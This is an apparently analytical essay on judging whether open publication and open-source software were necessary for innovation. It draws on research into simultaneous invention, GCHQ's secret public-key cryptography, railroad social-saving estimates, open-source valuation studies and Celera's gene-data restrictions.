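By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases. He too counted discoveries made years apart, provided the later scientist did not know of the earlier discovery. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas and held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that when only one person made a discovery, others would usually have made it too if they had not heard about it first. Brooke notes that his evidence included scientists' anxiety about being beaten to a result. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because Merton could claim of almost any solitary discovery that others would have made it if it had not been published.

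Merton (1963) was more cautious in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that a funder who pays for only one team to avoid duplication might delay an almost inevitable discovery by years.

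A list of duplicate inventions cannot show how common duplication is, because it leaves out the inventions that had no duplicates. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents. The writer Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for rivals to each. He found some kind of independent parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72.

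| Cases examined | What counted as a duplicate | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | A scientist said someone else had already published the result | About 2.5%, after Clancy's adjustment for unfinished projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams were working on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6%, which Clancy considers too high |
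| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | The patent office had to decide which of two applicants invented first | 0.02% |
| Potter's historic inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one independent success or near-success | 38% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers defined duplicates differently. Potter's wider total of 105 includes a 1926 transistor patent because it described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, although the inventor probably never built the device. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He admits that many of these were judgment calls and that he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.

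Michaël Bikard, a professor at the business school INSEAD, treats two papers as "idea twins" that share credit for one discovery when scientists repeatedly cite them side by side for a single point. He found 10,927 such pairs in a database of medical and biological research. As he explained in INSEAD Knowledge, he also scored each pair on how often other papers cite the two together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back, so that other researchers can set a stricter threshold. The count doesn't show how often discoveries are duplicated, because the method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

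In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) reviewed earlier studies and the histories of well-known inventions and concluded that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. If so, he argued, patents cannot be necessary to obtain inventions that nobody else would have made. John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked four of his 33 cases and, in a reply on IPWatchdog (2011), said they had found errors in all four. They argued that people who experimented "along similar lines" to James Watt had not invented his steam engine, and that simultaneous invention must be rare because the patent office saw few disputes over who invented first. Lemley (2011) answered in *Lemley Responds* that they had not challenged his account of the telegraph, the telephone or the computer, and that they had ignored the light bulb of Joseph Swan,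 a contemporary of Edison's.

Howells and Katznelson's definition is sensible for deciding who deserves a patent but too narrow for judging whether an inventor was necessary. Edison's and Swan's bulbs could differ in every detail relevant to a patent and still light the same room. But a label as broad as "steam engine" can make a crude pump look like a substitute for an efficient engine. An advocate should name the users who benefited and ask whether the rival product would have served them.

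Importance also explains much of the gap between Clancy's low rates and Potter's high one. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved averaged 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 12 percent.

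A typical paper or patent may therefore have no substitute for decades, while an invention that many people expect to matter probably has several. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter's list is weak evidence against this, because it includes some such inventions and still has a high rate of duplication. A free Unix was an obvious goal in 1991. Torvalds and the Jolitzes were working on one, as was Stallman's foundation, whose system was called Hurd.

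The same reasoning applies to patents. *The Angel is in the Big Picture*, a response to Lemley in the *Michigan Law Review*, distinguishes inventions that several people could soon make from those barely within one person's reach, and argues that society can get the easier kind with a smaller reward. So a company that defends a 20-year monopoly by citing its invention's value also has to show that no rival was close to making it too.

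### Rivals who read the same journals

The main objection to using this evidence against openness is that the duplicates arose where knowledge was openly shared. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Lemley cites, argues that simultaneous invention results from broad access to shared knowledge. Where people guard knowledge closely, few can invent anything, so both inventions and duplicates are rare. If Mokyr is right, the existence of a substitute may be an effect of open publication, and we cannot assume there would be a substitute without open publication.

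Wars provide a partial test, because they cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85 percent. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, the titles of American papers resembled those from Germany and its allies about as closely as they resembled each other. They then grew less alike each year until the war ended. If the discoveries had been inevitable, we might have expected the two sides to keep making the same ones.

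The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Soviet researchers developed whole fields in which Americans did little work, and the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that the Soviets had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But Clancy notes that the end of this isolation did not greatly change the total number of papers or the citations they received. The most important ideas may have reached the other side anyway, or each side may have found them independently.

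Both episodes support the objection, although similar titles are only a rough sign of similar discoveries. However, both episodes concern the exchange of publications. An advocate who imagines a world without open-source software usually assumes that scientific journals and university teaching would still exist. Programmers in that world could still read about operating systems, so the objection supports claims about open publications much better than claims about open code.

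### The secret invention of public-key cryptography

British intelligence ran something close to a test of invention in secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. Today the method protects card payments and most other traffic on the Web.

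James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had read about an idea from Bell Labs in the Second World War (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). The person receiving a phone call would add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper heard only noise, and then subtract it. The caller needed no secret, because the receiver hid the message. In 1969 Ellis realized that a coded text might work the same way, and in 1970 he wrote an internal report on the possibility, but he lacked a mathematical procedure for it.

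His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns the message into a number m smaller than n, raises it to the power n, and sends the remainder after dividing by n:

c = m<sup>n</sup> mod n.

Anyone who knows the two primes can recover m from c, but the primes are hard to work out from n if they are large enough. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. American academics later made the same discoveries independently.

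| Idea | GCHQ's internal reports | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A working scheme based on two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 and 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the scheme known as RSA, after their initials. Cocks's method is a variant of RSA that uses n as the power instead of letting the receiver choose it separately. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

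Most of the evidence for this history comes from GCHQ, which stood to gain credit from it. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned whether it was true, according to a note on an online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). The Aperiodical reported that GCHQ has since published two of Ellis's papers from 1970. Whitfield Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and his acceptance is stronger evidence than any statement by GCHQ because he had as much credit to lose as anyone.

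Working in secret, GCHQ had the central idea of public-key cryptography about six years before outsiders did. This refutes the claim that nobody would have invented it without open academic research on codes. But GCHQ still had access to open mathematics. Cocks had studied number theory at university, and the staff could read everything that academics published. The case therefore does not show what would have happened if mathematicians had kept their results secret too.

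Secrecy did prevent wide use. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman's published work with the ideas behind most security protocols regularly used on the internet. If no academic had found the method, GCHQ would still have had it, but banks and software companies could not have built on reports they had never heard of. They might have waited well beyond 1997, because GCHQ wanted to restrict public encryption. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, the agency pressed the British government before that year's general election to outlaw public-key encryption unless GCHQ held everyone's private keys.

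Merton pointed out in 1963 that people who call every discoverer but one superfluous assume that a discovery becomes public knowledge simply by being made. A substitute refutes a claim of necessity only if it would have reached the same users.

RSA was published openly, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held an American patent on it until 2000. For years, companies in the United States could read how the method worked but needed a licence to sell products that used it. The case therefore supports open publication, but it is no evidence that the method had to be free of patents to spread.

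### What a delay costs

If a substitute would have come later, an advocate can still defend openness by showing that the wait would have been expensive. We can estimate the cost with a simple model. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of B a year forever once it arrives, and we discount future benefits at a rate r. Having it today would be worth B/r. If it instead has a constant yearly rate of arrival λ, the average wait is 1/λ years and the expected value today is

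(B/r) × λ/(λ + r).

The second fraction is the average discount that the uncertain wait imposes.

Suppose a technology's yearly rate of arrival is 20 percent with openness and 10 percent without it, so the expected waits are 5 and 10 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the fraction of its value that remains after discounting for the wait is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80, with openness and 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, without it. The loss from 0.80 to 0.67 is one sixth of the technology's expected value with openness. An advocate who says the technology would never have arrived without openness counts the whole value, and so overstates the benefit of openness by a factor of six.

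The result depends heavily on how likely a substitute is. The rate with openness stays at 20 percent in every row of this table.

| Yearly rate without openness | Expected wait | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 years | 6% |
| 10% | 10 years | 17% |
| 5% | 20 years | 38% |
| 2% | 50 years | 64% |
| 0% | Forever | 100% |

At 2 percent, close to Clancy's rate for ordinary research, a delay claim is worth almost two thirds as much as a necessity claim. The evidence on simultaneous invention therefore matters even to someone who accepts that the technology would have arrived eventually. For a technology that many people were pursuing, the upper rows are more realistic.

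The model also assumes that the benefit lasts forever. A delay removes a larger share of the benefit if the benefit eventually ends, as with a vaccine that arrives after the epidemic. At a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 5, doubling the expected wait from 5 to 10 years reduces the value by only about 8 percent, because the distant future, which the delay hardly affects, counts for more. The yearly chance of a substitute appearing need not be constant either. Cheaper computers and a growing number of programmers probably made a free operating system more likely each year, which would shorten the wait for a substitute.

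### Asking the companies

The economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure how necessary patents were by asking firms what they would have done without them. For *Patents and Innovation* (1986), he surveyed 100 American manufacturers in 12 industries about their inventions from 1981 to 1983. Drug companies said they would not have developed 60 percent of theirs without patent protection. The figure was 38 percent for chemicals and at most 25 percent in every other industry. Makers of office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber products and textiles said patents had not been essential to any of their inventions.

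Mansfield asked 76 large American firms in seven industries a similar question about universities. In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), he reported that without recent academic research, about 11 percent of their new products and 9 percent of their new processes from 1975 to 1985 would have been substantially delayed or never developed. The share of products was 27 percent for drugs and about 1 percent for oil. Because these figures combine the two outcomes, we cannot tell how many of the products would never have appeared.

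The differences between industries are more believable than the individual percentages. Drug company executives had good reason to give a high answer, because they know it supports strong patents. Car makers had no obvious reason to understate the value of patents, so their answer of zero deserves more trust. Mansfield also had no comparison group like Falk's refused applicants, because every firm in his survey worked under the patent system.

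He also asked each firm only about its own plans. A drug company may be right that it would have dropped a project without a patent, but it can't know whether a university, a public laboratory or a foreign rival would have taken the project up. The survey covered only inventions that firms had gone on to develop, so it could count inventions that patents had made possible but not projects that firms had abandoned because someone else's patent blocked them.

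## Calculating the missing world: railroads and open-source software

The firms in Mansfield's surveys could report only on themselves, but economic historians have tried to calculate what a whole economy would have lost without a technology, starting with American railroads. In the 1950s many scholars assumed that the country could not have grown rich without railroads. Christopher Savage wrote in 1959 that their influence "can hardly be over emphasised", and the economist Walt Rostow thought they had been decisive in starting self-sustained growth.

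Robert Fogel tested this belief in a 1962 article and a 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. As *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) recounts, he pointed out that heavy use of a technology does not show that it is valuable. If railroads had been just as good as canals and a tiny fraction cheaper, they would have taken almost all the traffic, but the country would have gained almost nothing.

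### Social saving

Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places by the next best means:

social saving = (P<sub>alternative</sub> − P<sub>rail</sub>) × Q<sub>rail</sub>,

where P is the price per ton and Q<sub>rail</sub> is the number of tons that actually went by rail. Suppose a region sends 1 million tons of grain by rail at $8 a ton, and a canal would charge $10. The social saving is $2 million. If there is no canal and the only alternative is a wagon at $50 a ton, it is $42 million, although the railroad is the same.

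Fogel's own data showed a similar contrast. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving of the railroads in 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income. When he allowed for canals and rivers, he found that the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about 1 percent.

The formula also assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price, when in reality they would have shipped less. Suppose shippers in the example always spend $8 million on freight, whatever the price. At $50 a ton they would send only 160,000 tons. Their loss, measured as what the railroad was worth to them beyond what they paid, would be $8 million × ln(50/8), or about $14.7 million, rather than $42 million. With the canal, the corrected loss is about $1.8 million instead of $2 million. Assuming a fixed volume therefore overstates the loss only slightly when the alternative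 is nearly as good, but greatly when it is much worse. Leunig warns that social savings are least reliable for major inventions, which cut prices dramatically and create demand that hardly existed before.

### Fogel's answer for 1890

Fogel concentrated on agriculture. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) breaks his estimate into three parts. Without railroads, shipping farm goods from nine Midwestern markets to 90 markets in the East and South would have cost at most $73 million more a year. The loss from getting goods from the farm to the first market was larger, because farmers would have had to haul them much further by wagon. Fogel assumed that all farmland more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway would have gone out of use, and he counted its annual rent of about $154 million as lost. For land nearer the water, he put the extra transport cost at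 no more than $94 million. The total is $321 million, or 2.7 percent of a gross national product (GNP) of $12 billion.

That figure assumes no new canals. Fogel thought Americans without railroads would have dug some, so he studied the terrain and worked out routes and gradients. He concluded that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building and would have prevented 30 percent of the loss on trade within regions. This would reduce the total to about 2.1 percent of GNP. A cruder estimate for all freight, not just farm goods, came to no more than 4.7 percent.

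Fogel wanted to refute the claim that railroads were necessary, so it helped to assume that people would have shipped the same volume of goods without them. That assumption exaggerated the loss, and if even an exaggerated loss was small, the railroads were not indispensable. He later agreed with critics that historians should estimate how much less people would have shipped. If a 1 percent rise in the price of shipping cuts traffic by about 1 percent, his estimate of the agricultural loss falls by 28 percent.

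Other objections are harder to answer because they suggest that Fogel's figure was too low, or at least that nobody can tell whether it was. He used prices instead of costs, although a price cut that only moves money from a carrier to its customers does not make society richer. He also assumed that canals could have carried far more traffic at the same cost per ton, but congestion might have raised that cost or bigger boats might have lowered it.

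The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also lets other industries grow, and that if their costs fall as they grow, the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. David did not name any such industry, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, which offered perhaps 40,000 products in its 1897 catalogue. Sears could buy and store goods on that scale only because railroads could deliver them quickly and reliably to customers all over the country, which canals could not do. If there were many companies like Sears, Fogel's figure was not an upper limit.

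### What farmland prices suggest

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck approached the question through the price of farmland. A farm cannot move, so its price should reflect how cheaply the farmer can reach buyers. They mapped the railroads and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and gave each county a score for its access to markets. A simplified form of the score for county c is

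MA<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> τ<sub>cd</sub><sup>−θ</sup> L<sub>d</sub>,

where L<sub>d</sub> is the population of another county d, τ<sub>cd</sub> measures the cost of trading with it, and θ determines how sharply trade declines as that cost rises. A large city nearby adds a lot to a county's score, and a village across the mountains adds almost nothing.

Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared 2,327 counties in 1870 and 1890. Where market access rose by 1 percent more, the value of farmland rose by about 1.1 percent more. This result could reflect selection bias, since companies may have laid track where they expected land to become valuable anyway. But a county's market access also depends on track elsewhere in the country, and the result was similar when they counted only markets more than about 100 miles away. The effect also remained substantial when they controlled for each county's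 own track.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) estimated that American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 percent less without any railroads. That amounts to an annual loss of only 3.2 percent of GNP, which is closer to Fogel's result than the 60 percent figure suggests. Even if all farmland had become worthless, the annual loss would have been 5.35 percent of GNP, because land was only one part of the economy.

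Canals made more difference in Fogel's estimate than in the 2013 version, where his canals would have prevented just 13 percent of the loss in land value. Fogel had asked mainly whether a farm was within 40 miles of a waterway. But in 1890 the average wagon trip from a farm to a railroad was about 10 miles, so a farm 35 miles from a canal would still have been much worse off than with a railroad nearby. Better country roads would have prevented about 20 percent of the loss.

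Unlike Fogel, Donaldson and Hornbeck also did not present their figure as an upper limit. They left out gains to consumers and to other industries, and any effect of the railroads on invention.

### Why a later estimate was ten times as large

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) reached a much higher figure by dropping an assumption that both earlier studies had made, that the last dollar a business spent on labor, materials or equipment produced about a dollar's worth of goods. Under that assumption, a business that closes for lack of a railroad does little damage beyond the transport cost, because its workers and materials are worth just as much elsewhere.

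According to census records of manufacturing, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they kept prices high. Suppose a flour mill buys $80 of grain and labor a year and sells the flour for $100. If a new railroad lets the mill double its output at the same prices, society gains $20 a year on top of any saving in freight. If the railroad disappears and the mill shrinks back to its old size, society loses that $20, which a social saving does not count.

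The size of the total loss depends on how many people would have lived in the United States. If the population had stayed the same, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg define productivity here as the value of everything produced minus the cost of the inputs. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent for transport brings the loss to about 8 percent, three times his estimate. But real wages would have fallen by about a third, and many immigrants might then have stayed away. In the main version of the model, the population shrinks by 66 percent, which returns real wages to their actual level, and productivity falls by 26.7 percent.

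| Method | Loss without railroads in 1890 | Assumption with most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel's extra freight costs and lost farm rents | 2.7% of GNP | People ship the same goods, except from land too far from water |
| Farmland values | 3.2% of GNP | Land prices capture the whole gain |
| Manufacturing, same population | 5.5%, plus transport savings | Inputs produce more than they cost |
| Manufacturing, population free to fall | 26.7%, plus transport savings | Two thirds of the population is missing |

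The jump depends on the assumption that the value of what inputs produce can differ from their cost, not on the farmland data. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model implies a loss in land value worth 3.5 percent of GNP, close to the earlier result. If they assume that inputs produce exactly what they cost, the additional loss is zero. If they assume this only outside manufacturing, the 26.7 percent loss falls to 16.5 percent. With a population one third smaller, roughly the effect of removing immigrants and their American-born children, the loss is 14 percent.

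The 99 percent confidence interval around Hornbeck and Rotemberg's main estimate, 24.7 to 26.9 percent, reflects only uncertainty in measuring the gaps between inputs and output. It does not account for uncertainty about how the population would have changed. Holding the population fixed lowers the estimate to 5.5 percent, far outside the interval. They say that the truth probably lies between the two cases and that they could not directly estimate how immigration would have responded.

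The larger figure is also a loss to the United States, not necessarily to the world. Many of the missing people would have lived and worked in Europe, and the model does not include what they would have produced there. An advocate of national infrastructure may reasonably care only about American output, but should say that this is the measure being used.

Policy writers have already used the larger figure. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, cited an earlier version of the study in its *Fact of the Week* (2020). That version put the loss at 24.8 percent of GDP, and ITIF wrote that broadband had played "a very similar role in the modern economy". But the railroad result depends on how many people cheap freight drew to the United States, and broadband may not have had that effect.

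The studies agree more closely on how little canals would have helped. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that Fogel's canals would have prevented only 12 percent of the loss, close to Donaldson and Hornbeck's 13. Railroads that charged twice as much would have prevented 67 percent. So an expensive version of the same technology would have been a much better substitute than a cheap version of the old one. The same may be true of software, where the nearest substitute for a free program is usually a similar program that costs money.

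### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Benaich and Chalmers's claim that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The three started with data on which open-source packages companies use. One dataset covered code built into companies' products and another covered code on their websites, according to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*. To price each package, they counted its lines of code, used a standard model called COCOMO II to estimate the hours needed to write them, and multiplied those hours by programmers' wages.

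Writing all the widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of firms that use it, which gave $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding that to the $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times actual spending, so the paper's "3.5 times more" means about 3.5 times as much.

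This is a social saving, and it depends on the assumed alternative as heavily as Fogel's did. The $8.8 trillion is like the figure for wagons. It assumes that every firm would write its own copy of every package it now uses, without sharing the work or buying the result. Programmers would have to write the average dollar's worth of code about 2,100 times ($8.8 trillion divided by $4.15 billion). Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objected that companies would sell replacements if open source did not exist.

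Whitacre had tried to estimate the value of open source himself, as part of an effort to get its programmers paid, and the objection weakened his own estimates too.

In a passage that Whitacre quotes, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou openly assumed a world in which open-source software "has to be recreated at each firm". In an appendix they also tried the alternative, in which one firm rewrites the code and charges for it, and Whitacre reports that this gave only $177 million. He concluded that companies would spend almost nothing extra. His conclusion goes too far in the other direction, because $177 million is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the code, and no vendor could stay in business on that.

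The table shows how quickly the total falls if firms share the work. The group sizes are invented, and the calculation leaves out packages with few users.

| Who rewrites the code | Extra cost | Total software spending, compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm, alone | $8.8 trillion | 3.6 times |
| Groups of 10 firms | $880 billion | 1.26 times |
| Groups of 100 firms | $88 billion | 1.03 times |
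| One supplier, selling at cost | $4.15 billion | 1.001 times |

A supplier without competitors would charge more than the code cost to write, but even at ten times that cost, customers would pay $41.5 billion, about 1 percent of what companies spent on software.

Like Fogel's, the calculation also assumes that people would use just as much without the technology. A small shop that uses a free package to display photographs on its website would use fewer photographs rather than pay programmers $100,000 to write a replacement. For such users, the cost of a rewrite is a poor measure of what the package is worth.

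Some omissions make the estimates too low. Gaskell notes in *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* that the researchers left out operating systems, including Linux. The $4.15 billion is the cost of rewriting packages once, when their design is already known and other open-source software still exists. Inventing them without that software might have cost much more. Neither figure includes improvements that outsiders made only because they could read and change the code.

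Later accounts have repeated the original numbers, sometimes less precisely. The Open Logistics Foundation describes the $8.8 trillion as what companies would pay if they had to "buy or develop" the software, although the calculation excludes buying. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* is more careful and says that the cost of recreating the software depends on assumptions. The Linux Foundation also sponsored the study.

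### When the data cannot answer

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) offers a way to tell when a conclusion depends mostly on assumptions like these. A statistical model will produce an answer to any question, however absurd. If one more year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, a simple model implies that 50 more years will raise it by $50,000. King and Zeng call an answer model-dependent if it changes a lot when we switch to another model that fits the known facts equally well.

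Their test asks whether a counterfactual lies inside the range of observed cases. With one variable, that range runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, we plot the cases as points and stretch a rubber band around them. The area inside is the convex hull. Answering a counterfactual outside the hull requires extrapolation rather than interpolation.

Suppose an economist has observed a software industry at five dates and wants to know what makes software cheap. In Model A, open code lowers costs, and the predicted cost per user is 110 minus the percentage of code that is open. In Model B, the spread of computers lowers them, and the predicted cost per user is 120 minus the number of computers per 100 people. All the numbers are invented.

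| Case | Open code (%) | Computers per 100 people | Actual cost ($) | Model A ($) | Model B ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Date 2 | 30 | 38 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| Date 3 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 58 |
| Date 4 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Date 5 | 80 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| What if 40% and 50? | 40 | 50 | Unknown | 70 | 70 |
| What if 10% and 90? | 10 | 90 | Unknown | 100 | 30 |

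Both models fit the five dates to within a dollar. The first hypothetical case lies exactly halfway between dates 2 and 3, and the models agree about it. The second combines the open code of date 1 with the computers of date 5, two values that never occurred together. At every observed date, the number of computers exceeded the percentage of open code by 8 to 12. In this case the gap is 80, which puts it far outside the rubber band around the observed dates. Model A predicts that software would still cost $100, while Model B predicts $30. More careful statistics cannot show which prediction is right, because the five dates contain no evidence about this case.

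King and Zeng proved that this problem can grow with distance from the data. If two models agree near the data, and their slopes never exceed L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub>, their predictions at distance D can differ by up to about (L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub>) × D. This is an upper limit, so distant predictions may still agree. A case can lie in an empty part of the hull, so King and Zeng also measure how many observed cases are nearby.

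King and Zeng tried the test on a dataset that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. The data could help estimate what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990, because there had been autocracies much like Poland, but not if Canada had become one in 1996, because no autocracy resembled it. When they switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 cases fell inside the convex hull of the data. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, their reply to critics, defends the test for the usual situation in which researchers are not sure that their model is correct.

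Donaldson and Hornbeck made a similar check. Removing the railroads would have cut the average county's market access by 61 percent. Going back from 1890 to 1870 cuts it by 51 percent, so for most counties the imagined change was not much larger than one that had happened. The gap was wider among the hardest-hit counties. One in twenty would have lost at least 94 percent without railroads, compared with at least 80 percent when going back to 1870. Their estimate for farmland therefore stays fairly close to the evidence. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's scenario, with two thirds of the population missing, goes further beyond the evidence because nobody has observed how immigrants would respond to a modern industrial country without railroads.

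A world without open-source software is even further from anything on record. Every large economy in 2020 used open code. Even a firm that installed none of it bought products from suppliers that used it and hired programmers who had learned from it. Earlier decades had less open code, but they also had far fewer computers and no mass internet, so they resemble date 1 in the table. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou did not fit a statistical model to such cases, but they faced the same gap in the evidence. Their data show how many firms use each package, but not how many of those firms would have written a replacement, shared one, bought one or done without. Their figures of $4 billion and $8.8 trillion differ because they rest on different assumptions about what firms would have done.

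## What natural experiments on genes, mice and Bell patents found

Economists can compare a gene that anyone was free to study with a similar gene that one company controlled, whereas they cannot observe an economy without open-source software. They can compare the two genes by their follow-on innovation, which is the research and products that build on an earlier invention or body of data. Selection bias is a constant danger, because companies tend to patent what they expect to be valuable and public laboratories also choose what to work on first.

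### Celera's hold on 1,682 genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish sequencing human DNA (reading its chemical letters in order) by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and a new company, Celera, set out to do the same job in three years. The public project then moved its deadline to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

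The public project's laboratories had to post their data online within 24 hours, whereas Celera restricted its data by contract. Anyone could view Celera's data on a website or a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on the data. A gene became free to everyone as soon as the public project sequenced it too. Celera's customers knew this would happen by 2003, but Venter said "they didn't want to wait for it".

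Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, counted the papers that linked each known human gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes, or about 6 percent, under its contracts for up to two years. The simplest comparison is between those genes and the 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft.

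| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait, 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link, 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test, 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If scientists had studied the Celera genes and developed tests for them at the same rate as for the other genes, they would have published about 1,400 more papers on them, and about 40 more genes would have had a test.

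Part of this gap is selection bias. Some laboratories in the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease, so Celera was more likely to be first with less promising genes. Williams checked this by counting papers about each gene from 1970 to 2000, before Celera's draft. The Celera genes had fewer papers even then. Adjusting for these earlier papers shrank the gap in later publications from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33, and adjusting for the gene's position on the genome reduced it to 0.26. The gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.3.

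Williams summarizes the adjusted reductions as 20 to 30 percent of the average for all genes. The individual results range more widely, from 12 percent for publications to 35 percent for tentative links.

Such adjustments can remove only the differences that a researcher has measured. Williams therefore also used a method that economists call difference-in-differences. She took the change in research on Celera genes when they became free and subtracted the change over the same years in research on genes that had always been free. If a gene was less interesting both before and after, that difference cancels out. A rise in research budgets that affected all genes alike cancels out too. But the method fails if something else affected research on the Celera genes just as they became free.

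Measured this way, Celera's restrictions reduced publications by 0.11 per gene per year, about 45 percent of the average. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed higher. Williams found no temporary burst, which we would expect if scientists had merely held back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

Her most convincing test compares Celera genes only with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the order looks close to random. The 2003 genes caught up in papers per year, but scientists continued to know less about them. Their level of knowledge in any year was statistically indistinguishable from that of the 2002 genes a year earlier. This fits a delay claim but not a necessity claim. An extra year of restriction set knowledge back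 by about a year, which scientists had not made up by the end of the data, but research on the restricted genes never stopped.

In principle, licensing should have prevented even the delay. If a test is worth more than it costs to develop, its inventor and Celera can agree on a price that leaves both better off. Williams suggests that such deals failed partly because Celera developed gene-based products itself, so an outsider who described an idea to negotiate a license risked having Celera copy it. Another possible reason is that some academics, who could use the data for non-commercial research, were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

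These figures do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think its arrival sped up the public project. If it brought the whole genome forward by two years, this could easily outweigh a delay of up to two years for 6 percent of the genes. Williams takes Celera's sequencing as given and asks only whether another reward, such as a lump sum in exchange for free release, might have worked better than the contracts.

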